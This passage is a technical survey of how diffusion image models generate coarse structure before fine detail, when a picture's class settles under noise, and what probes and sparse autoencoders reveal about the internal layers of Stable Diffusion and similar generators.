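The equal-rate process was better at fine detail. Falck and colleagues fitted a line to the high-frequency part of each picture's spectrum, then used the line's two parameters in a simple classifier to tell generated pictures from real ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

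| Frequencies used | Accuracy on standard diffusion | Accuracy on equal-rate process |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% | 0.624 | 0.516 |
| Highest 15% | 0.643 | 0.521 |
| Highest 25% | 0.654 | 0.518 |

When the classifier received the lowest frequencies instead, its accuracy was close to chance for both processes. Standard diffusion's errors are therefore concentrated in fine detail, where FID may not detect them.

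Falck and colleagues argue that standard diffusion destroys fine detail too quickly for the usual sampler to reverse accurately. The sampler treats each small backward step as Gaussian, which is accurate only if the corresponding forward step adds little noise relative to the signal. At high frequencies, even one forward step adds a lot. For the first noising step, they measured the departure from a Gaussian as a KL divergence of 0.018 at a high frequency and 0.0003 at a low one. With noise that degraded all frequencies at the same rate, both were about 0.0001.

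The improvement could also come from the loss, because the equal-rate models were trained with a different one. Unlike the standard diffusion loss, it divides the squared error at each frequency by the signal variance at that frequency, so mistakes in fine detail count as much as mistakes in coarse structure. The experiment changed the noise and the loss together, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from each.

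Dieleman believes that diffusion works so well on images largely because of guidance and because designers can emphasise the frequencies that people see best. Each noise level corresponds roughly to a band of frequencies, so designers can do this by giving more weight to certain noise levels. The equal-rate models show that good small pictures don't require a coarse-to-fine order. They are weaker evidence of how much the weighting matters, since their loss weights the frequencies directly.

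### Attempts to generate fine detail first

Falck and colleagues also tried to reverse the order by giving the highest frequency the signal-to-noise ratio that the lowest normally has, and so on through the spectrum. They tested several schedules, changed the range of ratios and used up to 10,000 steps, but none of the models learned to produce proper pictures.

They treat this as partial evidence that generating fine detail first is difficult or inefficient, but say they cannot rule out that it is possible. One plausible reason for the difficulty is that a network can use coarse structure to work out where edges and surfaces belong, while fine detail alone leaves the overall brightness and colour open. The reversed process also requires extreme noise levels. In the two-frequency example, the coarse wave would need noise of variance 10,000 and the fine wave noise of variance 0.0001. The failure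 may be partly due to the difficulty of training a network on inputs with such a wide range.

The experiments give little support to the idea that the model learns on its own to separate coarse structure from fine detail. Any good denoiser trained on photographs with white noise added would generate coarse structure first. The attempt to reverse this order failed, so some orders may be much easier to learn than others. All of these tests used images of at most 128 by 128 pixels, far smaller than those commercial generators produce.

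### Whether the order holds for latents

Stable Diffusion and most of its successors add noise to latents, so the derivation applies to them only if latents have a similar spectrum. Latents do, although their spectrum is flatter. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports an exponent of about 1.29 for the latents of SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, compared with 2.05 for photographs. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power by a factor of about 2.4 in these latents and 4.1 in photographs. *Scale-wise Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2025) also found an approximate power law in the latents of Stable Diffusion 3.5, with slightly more power than expected at the highest frequencies.

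Skorokhodov, Girish and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders*, regard this extra high-frequency power as a defect. If the spectrum were flat, white noise would hide all frequencies at the same speed, and none would be generated before the others. They trained versions of the FLUX autoencoder and found that storing more numbers at each latent position, as newer autoencoders do, made high frequencies stronger. A stronger KL loss made the problem worse, because it adds random noise to the latents during training.

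Their remedy is an extra loss that trains the decoder to turn a shrunken copy of the latent into a shrunken copy of the picture. This pushes coarse structure in the latent to correspond to coarse structure in the picture. After 10,000 steps of this training, the FID of their largest image generator fell from 12.21 to 9.85. The same amount of extra training without the new loss lowered it to 10.62, so the loss accounts for only about a third of the gain. The evidence from two smaller generators is stronger, since ordinary extra training made them worse and the new loss made them better. With an autoencoder from another developer, the new loss brought no improvement over the original.

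Skorokhodov and colleagues want the spectrum of latents to match that of pictures, but Ning and colleagues argue that a somewhat flatter spectrum is easier to learn.

Current latent models follow this coarse-to-fine order closely enough that it can be used to save computation. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (Xiao, Yariv and colleagues, 2026) ran the early rounds of FLUX on a smaller latent grid, which cannot hold high frequencies, then enlarged the grid when those frequencies were due to emerge and filled them with noise of the right strength. Generation became 1.66 times faster without retraining, while the score on GenEval, a benchmark for objects and their positions, fell from 0.698 to 0.654. The early rounds evidently make little use of the high frequencies. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) tracked each frequency band of a latent during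 generation and also found that the low bands settled early and the high ones only at the end.

High frequencies in the latent differ from high frequencies in the picture. With a downsampling factor of 32, each latent position covers 32 by 32 pixels, so even the finest wave in the latent grid spans 64 pixels per cycle, which is large enough to separate a dog's head from its body. The detail within each block is stored in the many numbers at that position, so the grid's frequencies do not describe it directly.

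In *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025) took an autoencoder with this downsampling factor and 128 numbers per position, split its latents into low and high frequencies, and decoded each part separately. The low frequencies gave a blurry picture with only basic colours and layout. The high frequencies gave far more of the detail and more of what they call semantic information. They judged this from example pictures rather than measuring it, but it contradicts the assumption that the coarse part of a latent holds the content.

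### Coarse does not mean semantic

Many papers treat low-frequency content and semantic content as nearly the same. *SPAE* (2026), for instance, uses low frequency as a "coarse proxy" for global structure and semantic content. The proxy often works because large objects and the layout of a scene appear at low frequencies, but it fails when low-frequency content carries no semantic information or when semantic content depends on fine detail.

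A change can be coarse without being semantic. If a camera on a tripod photographs a sleeping dog at noon and again at dusk, the change in light alters the picture's lowest and strongest frequencies, but the objects and their arrangement stay the same. A diffusion model would determine this difference in its earliest rounds, before the dog's outline is sharp. Such variation is common. For ImageNet photographs, Ning and colleagues found that frequencies below 0.1 cycles per pixel contain about 91% of the variance among pictures of the same class. Some of this variance is in layout, but none of it changes the kind of object.

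A fine-scale change can also be semantic. Falck and colleagues made pictures of up to 50 white pixels scattered at random on a black background, as a stand-in for astronomical and medical images. The number and positions of the dots are the only content, and a slight blur makes the exact positions hard to recover. Standard diffusion produced too many dots on average, while the equal-rate process produced the right number. The number of dots also determines the total brightness, which is the lowest frequency, so the result is not purely about fine detail. But placing a dot on a particular pixel requires the high frequencies.

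The power spectrum also leaves out phase, which determines where the stripes of each wave fall. Shifting the phases at random turns a photograph of a dog into a cloudy pattern with the same power at every frequency. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore predicts when each band of frequencies emerges, but not when the image becomes a picture of a dog. Researchers have to track the content itself to find that out, for example by looking for the noise level at which a picture abruptly changes class.

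## The noise level at which an image changes class

Researchers find the noise level at which an image changes class by adding noise to a photograph up to a chosen step, denoising it with a diffusion model and checking what has changed. When Ho and colleagues ran a forward-backward experiment like this on faces, a little noise changed only the fine details.

### Old parts in a new object

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, ran the experiment on ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Their diffusion model had 1,000 noising steps and used no class labels, so only the noisy picture guided what it restored.

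With little noise, a leopard came back as a leopard with slightly different eyes. With more noise, the class changed, but parts of the old picture remained in the new object. The leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears in one run, and a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots in another. A dog's paws and ears reappeared on a jaguar, and the shape of a car's headlights reappeared in the armrests of a sofa.

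To measure this, Sclocchi and colleagues used 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet class. They ran each original and its regenerated version through ConvNeXt, a CNN trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and compared the activations at every layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation patterns point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The early layers respond to small, local features, and the last layer gives a score for each class.

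The early layers began to change at the lowest noise levels and gradually became less similar. The class scores stayed similar until about step 500, the middle of the process, and then dropped sharply. After that drop, the early layers went from being the least similar to the most similar. ResNet classifiers showed the same pattern.

The curve may make the drop look sharper than it is, because it shows the most common similarity among the 10,000 pictures at each noise level, not the average. If some pictures keep their class and others lose it, the most common value jumps as soon as the pictures that lose their class outnumber those that keep it, even if their number grows gradually.

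### The Random Hierarchy Model

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the pattern with artificial data whose hidden structure is known exactly. The data come from the Random Hierarchy Model, a small grammar that produces strings of symbols. It starts from one symbol, the class, and replaces it with a short string, then replaces every symbol in that string in the same way, and so on. Only the last string is visible. In a picture, the class might be a dog, the symbols in between its head and legs, and the visible symbols small patches of the image.

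The model has four parameters:

- $v$ is the number of symbols available at each level.
- $s$ is the branching factor, the number of symbols that replace each symbol.
- $L$ is the depth, the number of rounds of replacement.
- $m$ is the number of alternative rules for each symbol.

The rules are chosen at random once and stay the same for the whole dataset. No two symbols share a replacement, so a complete string always determines its class.

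Take 4 symbols, branching factor 2, depth 3 and 2 rules per symbol. The full model has separate rules for each level, but one set is enough for an illustration:

| Symbol | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | AB | CD |
| B | BA | DC |
| C | AC | DB |
| D | BD | CA |

Class A can become CD, then AC BD, and finally AB DB DC CA. Producing a string takes one choice of rule at the top, two at the next level and four at the last, so each class has $2^{1+2+4}=128$ strings. The general formula is $m^{(s^L-1)/(s-1)}$. The four classes together have 512 legal strings, fewer than 1% of the $4^8=65{,}536$ possible with 4 symbols in 8 positions. This is why some symbols in a string give information about the others.

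### Inferring hidden symbols from damaged strings

Suppose noise has erased every second letter of the string, leaving A\_ D\_ D\_ C\_. The first pair must be AB or AC, so its parent is A or C. The second pair must be DC or DB, so its parent is B or C. Of the four possible pairs of parents, only AB and AC are legal, so the first parent is A and the first missing letter is B.

The rest of the string is less certain. Four legal strings fit the remaining letters, three from class A and one from class D. Since all legal strings are equally likely, the probability of class A is 75%.

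Belief propagation does this calculation efficiently for trees of any size. Each visible symbol passes its parent a list of probabilities for its own value. The parent then scores each of its possible values $y$ by adding up the rules that could have produced its children:

$$\nu(y)\;\propto\sum_{y\,\to\,x_1\ldots x_s}\;\prod_{i=1}^{s}\nu(x_i)$$

Here $\nu(x_i)$ is the probability that child $i$ has the value $x_i$. The algorithm passes the lists up to the class and a second set back down, so the probabilities for each symbol depend on the whole string. These probabilities are exact on a tree. Drawing a new string from them gives the same result as using a perfect diffusion model for this data.

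### Why the class fails abruptly

The class is inferred from the visible symbols level by level, with each inference relying on the one below. If the evidence about the symbols is good enough, the rules correct more errors than they pass on, and confidence grows at each level. With slightly worse evidence, confidence shrinks instead. In a deep tree these changes accumulate, so a small difference in the evidence decides whether the class is nearly certain or a guess.

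Sclocchi and colleagues calculated how confidence changes from one level to the next, averaged over random draws of the rules. If $p$ is the probability given to the correct symbol at one level, the probability one level up is

$$p'=\frac{(v^s-1)\,p^s+(m-1)(1-p^s)}{(v^s-1)\,p^s+(mv-1)(1-p^s)}$$

A symbol's children can form $v^s-1$ wrong strings. Of these, $mv-1$ are nevertheless legal, and $m-1$ of the legal ones still stand for the correct symbol. For the parameters of the small example, this simplifies to $p'=(14p^2+1)/(8p^2+7)$. Repeating the step gives the following probabilities for the correct class, where 0.25 is chance:

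| Probability of each correct visible symbol | Depth 3 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The threshold is at 0.5, which corresponds to a noise level of 2/3 on a scale from 0 (every symbol known) to 1 (no information). The transition is barely visible in a tree of depth 3, but at depth 20 the class is almost certain below that noise level and little better than a guess above it.

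A threshold exists only if $sm(v-1)/(v^s-1)$ is below 1, and here it is 0.8. With too many rules, most strings are legal and neighbouring symbols carry little information about one another, so even slight noise makes the class unrecoverable in a very deep tree.

A visible symbol doesn't depend on such a chain. It has its own noisy evidence and some from a few neighbouring symbols, so its chance of surviving falls gradually as noise increases. Above the threshold, the model picks the class almost at random but still has some evidence about the visible symbols. This would explain why a butterfly can have a leopard's spots.

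Exact calculations on trees of depth 10 with 32 symbols gave crossing curves like those from ConvNeXt. Sclocchi and colleagues also trained a CNN to classify strings from trees of depth 7, and its layers followed the same pattern. This result supports using a classifier's layers as proxies for levels of a hierarchy, at least where a hierarchy is known to exist.

All these calculations assume a perfect denoiser that is given the rules. The transition is then a property of the data and the noise, and any good denoiser would show it, however it works inside. The transition is therefore weaker evidence for the second step in the argument about abstraction, that the separation comes from the model itself.

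### Changes that come in chunks

If hidden symbols control whole groups of visible ones, regenerating a picture or text should change it in blocks. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, tested this by repeating the experiment many times from the same starting point. For each position $i$, they recorded whether the symbol had changed, and calculated the covariance $C_{ij}$ between changes at positions $i$ and $j$. Their summary measure is the susceptibility:

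$$\chi=\frac{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}$$

If all positions change independently, $\chi$ is 1. If they change in fixed blocks of five, it is 5.

In the Random Hierarchy Model, $\chi$ peaks at the noise level where the class is lost. With less noise, only hidden symbols near the bottom change, and each affects a short stretch. Near the threshold, symbols much higher up also change, and each change alters everything below it. With still more noise, the original has so little influence that positions match it mostly by chance.

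For text, the researchers used a masked diffusion model, which hides tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise and then fills them in. They regenerated each of 300 128-token Wikipedia passages 50 times per noise level. At low noise a few isolated words changed, and at intermediate levels clusters of words changed together. The clusters were largest, at 7 to 8 tokens, when the model had to fill in about 60% of the passage.

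The image experiment used 344 ImageNet photographs and generated 128 new versions of each at every noise level. Every picture was divided into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and each patch was represented by a CLIP vector to measure how far it moved between the original and the new version. Changes in different patches were most strongly correlated after 60 to 70% of the noising steps, which is also where the class changed. In the earlier experiment, which used a different diffusion model, the class changed near 50%.

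A comparison with artificial fields of random values shows that coarse-to-fine order alone does not produce this peak. The fields had a power-law spectrum like that of photographs but no hidden variables, and the distance over which changes were linked kept growing until the last noising step.

### Learning local rules before global ones

The theory also predicts the order in which a diffusion model learns. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues trained models on strings from the Random Hierarchy Model and checked which rules the generated strings obeyed (*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, 2025). The models learned the lowest-level rules first. The number of examples they needed for level $\ell$ grew as $m^{\ell+1}$, where $m$ is the number of rules per symbol, so with 8 rules per symbol each further level takes eight times as many examples.

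Favero and colleagues explain this by describing how a network could learn the rules. In the small grammar above, AB and CD are interchangeable because both stand for A. A network can detect this because the two pairs occur next to the same things. Once it represents them as one symbol, it can identify interchangeable groups at the next level. The correlations that reveal the rules are weaker at higher levels, so detecting them takes more examples.

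A text model trained on about 10 billion tokens developed in the expected order, producing first a jumble of words, then phrases that made sense locally, and finally longer coherent stretches. Correlations between its tokens extended over increasingly long distances. An image model trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels first produced textures, then broad areas of colour and vague structures, then object-like shapes, and finally coherent scenes. Favero and colleagues compared its pictures with real ones using the layers of a ResNet-18 classifier, and found that the pictures matched at the early layers first and at the deep layers last.

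During training, the model thus learns local detail before global structure, so a half-trained model can produce convincing fur even when the animal as a whole is unconvincing. Generation goes in the opposite order, settling the broad layout first.

### A class transition without a hierarchy

A sudden change of class can occur in data without a hierarchy, so it is not by itself evidence of one. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, derived such a change for data that consist of only two round clusters. They paused generation at some noise level, made two copies of the sample and let each continue with its own random noise. Copies made early in generation end in the same cluster half the time, as expected by chance, while copies made later always do. The change is more abrupt when the data have more dimensions.

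It is abrupt because evidence about the class adds up over many dimensions. Under heavy noise, a single pixel says almost nothing about whether a picture shows a panda or a seashore, but thousands of pixels together can settle it. Biroli and colleagues predict that the change occurs when

$$\Lambda\,a_t=1$$

where $a_t$ is again the factor from the noising equation and $\Lambda$ is the variance of the data in the direction in which they vary most. For large $\Lambda$, this is almost the condition under which signal and noise are equally strong at a given frequency, except that it applies to the main direction of variation.

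The formula was tested on five image datasets with two classes each, one of them made up of pandas and seashores from ImageNet. $\Lambda$ ranged from about 3 to 61. Rescaling time by the predicted value made the curves for all five look much alike. The formula uses no information about parts and wholes.

The classes do not have to differ in their average picture. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a result by Achilli and colleagues that covers classes differing only in collective properties. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that their definition requires only that an ideal classifier can still tell the classes apart after a little noise is added. One example is chains of up-and-down spins at different temperatures, which differ in how often neighbouring spins point the same way. This is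 a local statistic, so the chains differ in texture in the sense of Gatys and colleagues. Generation can therefore settle suddenly on one texture over another, which means that a sudden choice between classes is not evidence that they differ in semantic content.

*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the theory of Biroli and colleagues to models of discrete symbols, the type used for text.

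Classes without any hierarchy can also make the block size peak. Suppose that a new class changes all $d$ patches of a picture, and that each patch can also change on its own. If $q$ is the probability of a new class and $r$ the probability that a given patch changes independently, then

$$\chi=1+(d-1)\,\frac{q(1-r)}{q+r-qr}$$

With 49 patches, $\chi$ is about 2 under light noise ($q=0.01$, $r=0.3$), 17 at the class change ($q=r=0.5$), and 1.5 under heavy noise ($q=0.999$, $r=0.99$). Sclocchi and colleagues used random fields without classes as a comparison, so their results don't rule out this explanation. If it were correct, however, distant patches would change together as strongly as neighbouring ones, whereas the links measured in photographs weaken with distance. A stricter comparison would use data with both separate classes and smooth variation across the picture.

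### Clusters within clusters

Diffusion models also settle broad categories before narrow ones, which might seem to require a hierarchy of parts. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) measured this on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are kinds of vehicles and animals. Khilar paused the generation of 320 pictures at 12 noise levels each, restarted it 12 times from every pause, and counted the resulting classes. The model settled on vehicle or animal at roughly twice the noise level at which it settled on the exact class.

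But Khilar predicted most of this order by describing each class with only its average picture and the covariance of its pixels. The predicted transitions correlated with the measured ones at 0.89. Cats and deer may separate late simply because their pictures have more similar statistics than those of frogs and aeroplanes.

*Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of tree. One describes how a single picture is built from parts, as in the Random Hierarchy Model. The other describes how a collection of pictures divides into clusters, smaller clusters within those, and so on. The paper analyses data that have only the second kind. The output of a perfect denoiser still settled into a large cluster first, then into smaller and smaller ones. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) likewise recovers a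 tree of clusters, with individual pictures as its leaves, from models trained on handwritten digits and clothing. Neither kind of tree implies the other; for example, a dog belongs among the animals however its picture is put together.

Khilar's results also bear on whether the transition reveals anything about the network. For EDM, a diffusion model from NVIDIA, commitments between classes matched those calculated from noisy real pictures about as well as two halves of the real data matched each other, after a correction for the classes EDM produces too often. One would expect this match if the data determine the transition. An older model committed about 20% too late even after the correction.

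### What still points to a hierarchy of parts

Most of the image measurements use a classifier or a similar encoder, which can exaggerate how sudden a change is. Training pushes a classifier to give all leopards similar scores and to separate them from all butterflies, so a gradual change in a picture can cause an abrupt change in the scores. In Khilar's study, just compressing the scale of a classifier's scores shifted the apparent transitions by a median factor of 4.5. The order of the transitions was much more reliable, with a correlation of 0.96 between two classifiers.

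Khilar and Biroli and colleagues counted the classes of finished pictures, which is less open to this problem because the classifier only has to label the final image. Their counts confirm that the class is settled partway through generation, but they provide no evidence about parts.

The old parts that remain in new objects are some evidence for the Random Hierarchy Model, which predicts that such details survive a change of class. In Biroli and colleagues' two clusters, the class is the last thing to disappear as noise increases. With 10,000 dimensions, each dimension has lost nearly all its signal by then, so a detail like a leopard's spots could not survive after the class is lost. But the old parts may survive because of their low frequency. Large dark spots and the outline of a headlight are fairly coarse patterns that withstand a lot of noise, and the denoiser may turn the remaining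 blobs into parts of a new object. The two images would then also have similar features in the early layers of ConvNeXt. One could test between these explanations by checking whether fine details also survive when they belong to a recognisable part, such as an eye.

Photographs also differ from the trees in the Random Hierarchy Model, where every symbol has one parent and a fixed place. A dog in a photograph can stand anywhere, hide part of a fence and cast a shadow whose shape depends on both the dog and the sun. Sclocchi and colleagues present their account as complementary to the frequency-based one and note that real language may need models that account more for context.

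Their text experiment is the best evidence for a hierarchy because it avoids several of these problems. It compares tokens directly, without a classifier, and hiding tokens doesn't remove fine detail before coarse structure. The changes occur in local blocks, which a change of topic across the whole passage would not explain, and the blocks grow and then shrink, as the theory predicts. At 7 to 8 tokens, though, they are only about as long as a phrase or a short clause. That supports some grouping of words into larger units, but not a tree that extends to the meaning of the whole passage.

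## What the layers of the denoising network represent

The data and the noise can determine when a picture's layout and class settle, however the network works inside. To find out how the network itself represents these properties, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. Their experiments test three different claims:

1. A property can be decoded if a probe, a small model trained on the activations, can read it from them.
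2. The network uses the property if changing the relevant activations changes the picture in the expected way.
3. The property is at a higher level than others if they depend on it and it can stay the same while they vary.

A probe might detect a dog's breed in activations that later layers do not use. A network might also use both breed and fur colour without either depending on the other. Only a claim that features are organised in levels bears directly on abstraction, and it is harder to test than a claim that a feature can be decoded or that the network uses it.

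### Where a feature sits

Stable Diffusion's U-Net shrinks the grid of activations along its down path and enlarges it along its up path. The bottleneck between them has the smallest grid, which in Stable Diffusion v1.4 is 8 by 8 positions with 1,280 numbers at each. Transformer blocks at several depths combine information across positions and from the prompt, and each block adds an update to the activations it receives. Skip connections carry activations directly from the down path to the up path, so a lot of the information about a picture never passes through the bottleneck.

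Many newer generators use a diffusion transformer, which keeps the grid at one size throughout. In FLUX, a 512 by 512 pixel picture is represented by 1,024 positions with 3,072 numbers at each. The first 19 blocks process text and image with separate weights and connect them through attention, and the remaining 38 process both together. *MMDiff* (2026) points out that such a network has no shrinking grid to create a hierarchy, so any specialisation must come from attention across layers and denoising steps.

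In both designs, locating a feature means giving its block, its position in the grid and the denoising step.

### Editable directions and early probes

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found that the U-Net's bottleneck is convenient for editing a picture's content. Adding a shift to the bottleneck's activations could make a face smile, and the same shift worked on different faces. The diffusion models had been trained without captions, although Kwon, Jeong and Uh used CLIP to find the shifts.

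In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for scene geometry in Stable Diffusion. They trained linear probes to predict, from the activations at each position, how far away that part of the scene is and whether it belongs to the main object or the background. The probes worked early in generation, when the partly denoised picture still looked like noise to people. To test whether the network uses this information, they kept the prompt and the starting noise the same and altered the activations until the probe predicted a different foreground. The finished pictures changed to match. This is evidence that the network uses the information the probes decode, but it doesn't show that the foreground is represented at a higher level than, say, colour.

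According to *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), studies of U-Nets found that cross-attention layers bring in semantic and compositional information from the prompt, while self-attention layers, which connect image positions to one another, have more to do with spatial layout.

### Training a sparse autoencoder on a generator

A probe can only find properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list, because it learns its own set of features from the activations. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

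$$s=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+b')\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and zeroes the rest, and ReLU zeroes any negative scores that remain. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's vector, and the reconstruction $\hat h$ adds up the active features' vectors, weighted by their scores. The vectors $b$ and $b'$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$, with an extra term that reactivates unused features.

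Suppose an activation has two numbers, the offsets are zero, and the three feature vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. If the encoder uses the same vectors, the activation $(3,4)$ gets scores of 3, 4 and 5. With $k=1$, only the third feature stays active, and $5\times(0.6,0.8)$ reproduces the activation exactly. Having more features than numbers makes such short descriptions possible.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising rounds. They ran the model on 1.5 million captions and recorded each block's update at every position in a 16 by 16 grid, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Their main autoencoders had 5,120 features, at most 160 of which could be active at one position.

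Training uses no labels, so researchers have to interpret the features afterwards. They look at the pictures and regions where a feature is most active, then add its vector to the block's update at chosen positions and see what changes. For example, Surkov and colleagues found a feature for tiger fur and used it to put tiger fur on a pirate's face.

A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations accurately may still have few useful features. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 such autoencoders on diffusion transformers. One accounted for 99.97% of the variation in the activations while using only 1.5% of its features.

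### Composition, detail and texture in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo has 11 transformer blocks that use the prompt. Surkov and colleagues switched them off one at a time and examined the resulting images. Four blocks around the bottleneck had the largest effects, so they trained sparse autoencoders on those. Switching off the last block before the bottleneck changed the framing and the size and orientation of objects. Most colours and textures disappeared when they switched off the second block after the bottleneck. Users of the model already knew these two blocks as the "composition" and "style" blocks. The first block after the bottleneck seemed to add local details, and the role of the bottleneck block was hard to describe.

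They also tested these impressions with several measurements. To see what a feature produces on its own, they activated it with an empty prompt and used CLIP to compare the picture with the word "texture". They calculated how much colours vary in the regions where a feature is active. They also strengthened features and measured how much the pixels changed inside and outside those regions. The colour and pixel measures run from 0 to 765.

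| Block | Suggested role | Similarity to "texture" | Colour variation | Pixel change inside the region | Pixel change outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the bottleneck | Composition | 0.16 | 86 | 129 | 106 |
| Bottleneck | Unclear | 0.14 | 85 | 60 | 30 |
| First after the bottleneck | Local detail | 0.18 | 86 | 89 | 37 |
| Second after the bottleneck | Colour, texture and style | 0.20 | 74 | 99 | 35 |

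For comparison, random pictures scored 0.13 for texture and photographs of real textures scored 0.18. The style block has the highest texture score and the most uniform colours, as expected. The colour difference is modest compared with the variation between individual features within a block, which is about 15 to 20 points. The pixel changes are consistent with a composition block, because editing one of its features changes the rest of the picture almost as much as the region where the feature is active. But any edit with widespread effects would give the same numbers, whether or not it rearranged the scene.

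Surkov and colleagues then built an editing benchmark, RIEBench, from 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. The model generates both images in a pair from the same noise, and a segmentation network outlines the pig and the bunny. The researchers rank features by how much more active they are in one outlined region than in the other, then move the top features from one generation into the other. A good edit brings the image closer to the new prompt (measured by CLIP similarity) while changing it as little as possible (measured by LPIPS).

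The sparse features gave a better trade-off than individual neurons or whole activations in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was object deletion, where the object sometimes moved instead of disappearing. The style block supplied the most selected features for changes of colour, material, background and style. The detail block supplied the most for the other edits, including changes of object and pose.

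The supposed composition block supplied few features for any kind of edit, which surprised Surkov and colleagues. This may be because the benchmark compares pictures with the same starting noise and nearly the same prompt. Such pictures tend to share a composition, so composition features would differ little between them and rank low. The benchmark therefore supports the roles of the detail and style blocks better than the role of the composition block, for which the evidence comes mainly from inspecting pictures.

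The counts also don't match a split between semantic content and texture. Replacing a pig with a bunny changes what the picture shows, yet most of the selected features came from the detail block. Surkov and colleagues suggest that one block first sets the composition, later ones add detail, and the style block fills in colour and texture. The blocks would then have different roles, but content would be spread over at least two of them.

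### Reading the layout from the first pass

SDXL Turbo can finish a picture in one round, so it is less suited to studying how representations change during generation. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied Stable Diffusion v1.4 over 50 rounds in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation, on the bottleneck and the nearest transformer block on either side.

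The researchers labelled the features automatically, using other networks to outline and name the objects in 40,000 finished pictures. A feature received an object's name if the region where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object's region. For 5,000 new prompts, the researchers then used the active features to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. They scored predictions by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and actual regions share divided by the area they cover together.

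The score was already about 0.26 for bottleneck activations from the network's first pass, before the sampler had removed any noise. At that point the network's estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable. A score of 0.26 indicates a rough match, since two regions of equal size get that score when they share about 41% of their area. Some of the match may reflect where such objects usually appear rather than the particular picture. Predictions improved until the middle of generation and then levelled off.

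The sampler adds no fresh noise, so the prompt and the starting noise together determine the whole picture. The network has both in its first pass, which makes the early layout less surprising. The new finding is that the network has already computed part of the layout by then, in a form that a simple method can extract.

Tinaz and colleagues also tested what they could still change at each stage. For layout, they tried to confine an object, such as a dog or a book, to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and suppressing them elsewhere. For style, they added a feature such as "cartoon" everywhere and counted any increase in CLIP similarity to the target style as a success.

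| Stage | Object in the intended quarter (chance is 25%) | Picture closer to the target style | Change in the picture from the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it a consistent style. Middle-stage edits successfully changed the style, and objects mostly stayed in place. Late edits altered only small details of texture. The middle stage also separated an object's position from its identity. When the researchers tried to move a book to the top left of one picture, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left turned into a book.

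The comparison between stages is not entirely even. The layout edits were ten times as strong in the early stage as in the middle one. Stronger edits in the middle stage might also have moved objects, although the weaker ones already caused visible distortion. For style, the researchers chose the middle-stage features by inspecting pictures, then matched early and late features to them by label similarity, which probably favoured the middle stage.

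These edits come close to testing whether layout is at a higher level than style. Changing the layout early alters everything that comes later, while changing the style midway through denoising leaves the layout largely intact. But the standard noising process alone would produce a similar order. The edits show that the network uses layout and style at different times, which it could do without representing layout at a higher level.

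Tinaz and colleagues found no strong specialisation for composition among the three blocks. They could read the layout from all of them, most accurately from the one after the bottleneck. This need not contradict Surkov and colleagues, because a block that adds fur has to put it on the animal. One can therefore read the animal's position from that block's update even if another block determined the position.

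### Depth and level of detail

The evidence doesn't support the idea that a denoising network's layers are ordered by abstraction as simply as a classifier's, with the most abstract features in the bottleneck and increasingly fine ones along the up path.

*Revelio*, by Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, trained sparse autoencoders on each layer's activations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over all positions. The inputs were photographs with a little noise added and an empty prompt. With photographs of cats and dogs, bottleneck features grouped animals by pose or position, such as dogs in profile. Features from the second stage of the up path responded to breeds, such as Persian cats, and those from the third stage to textures, such as grass. GPT-4o rated 47% of the second-stage features as fine-grained, compared with 25% for the bottleneck and 28% for the third stage. If recognising a breed counts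 as finer than recognising grass, the level of detail rises and then falls along the up path.

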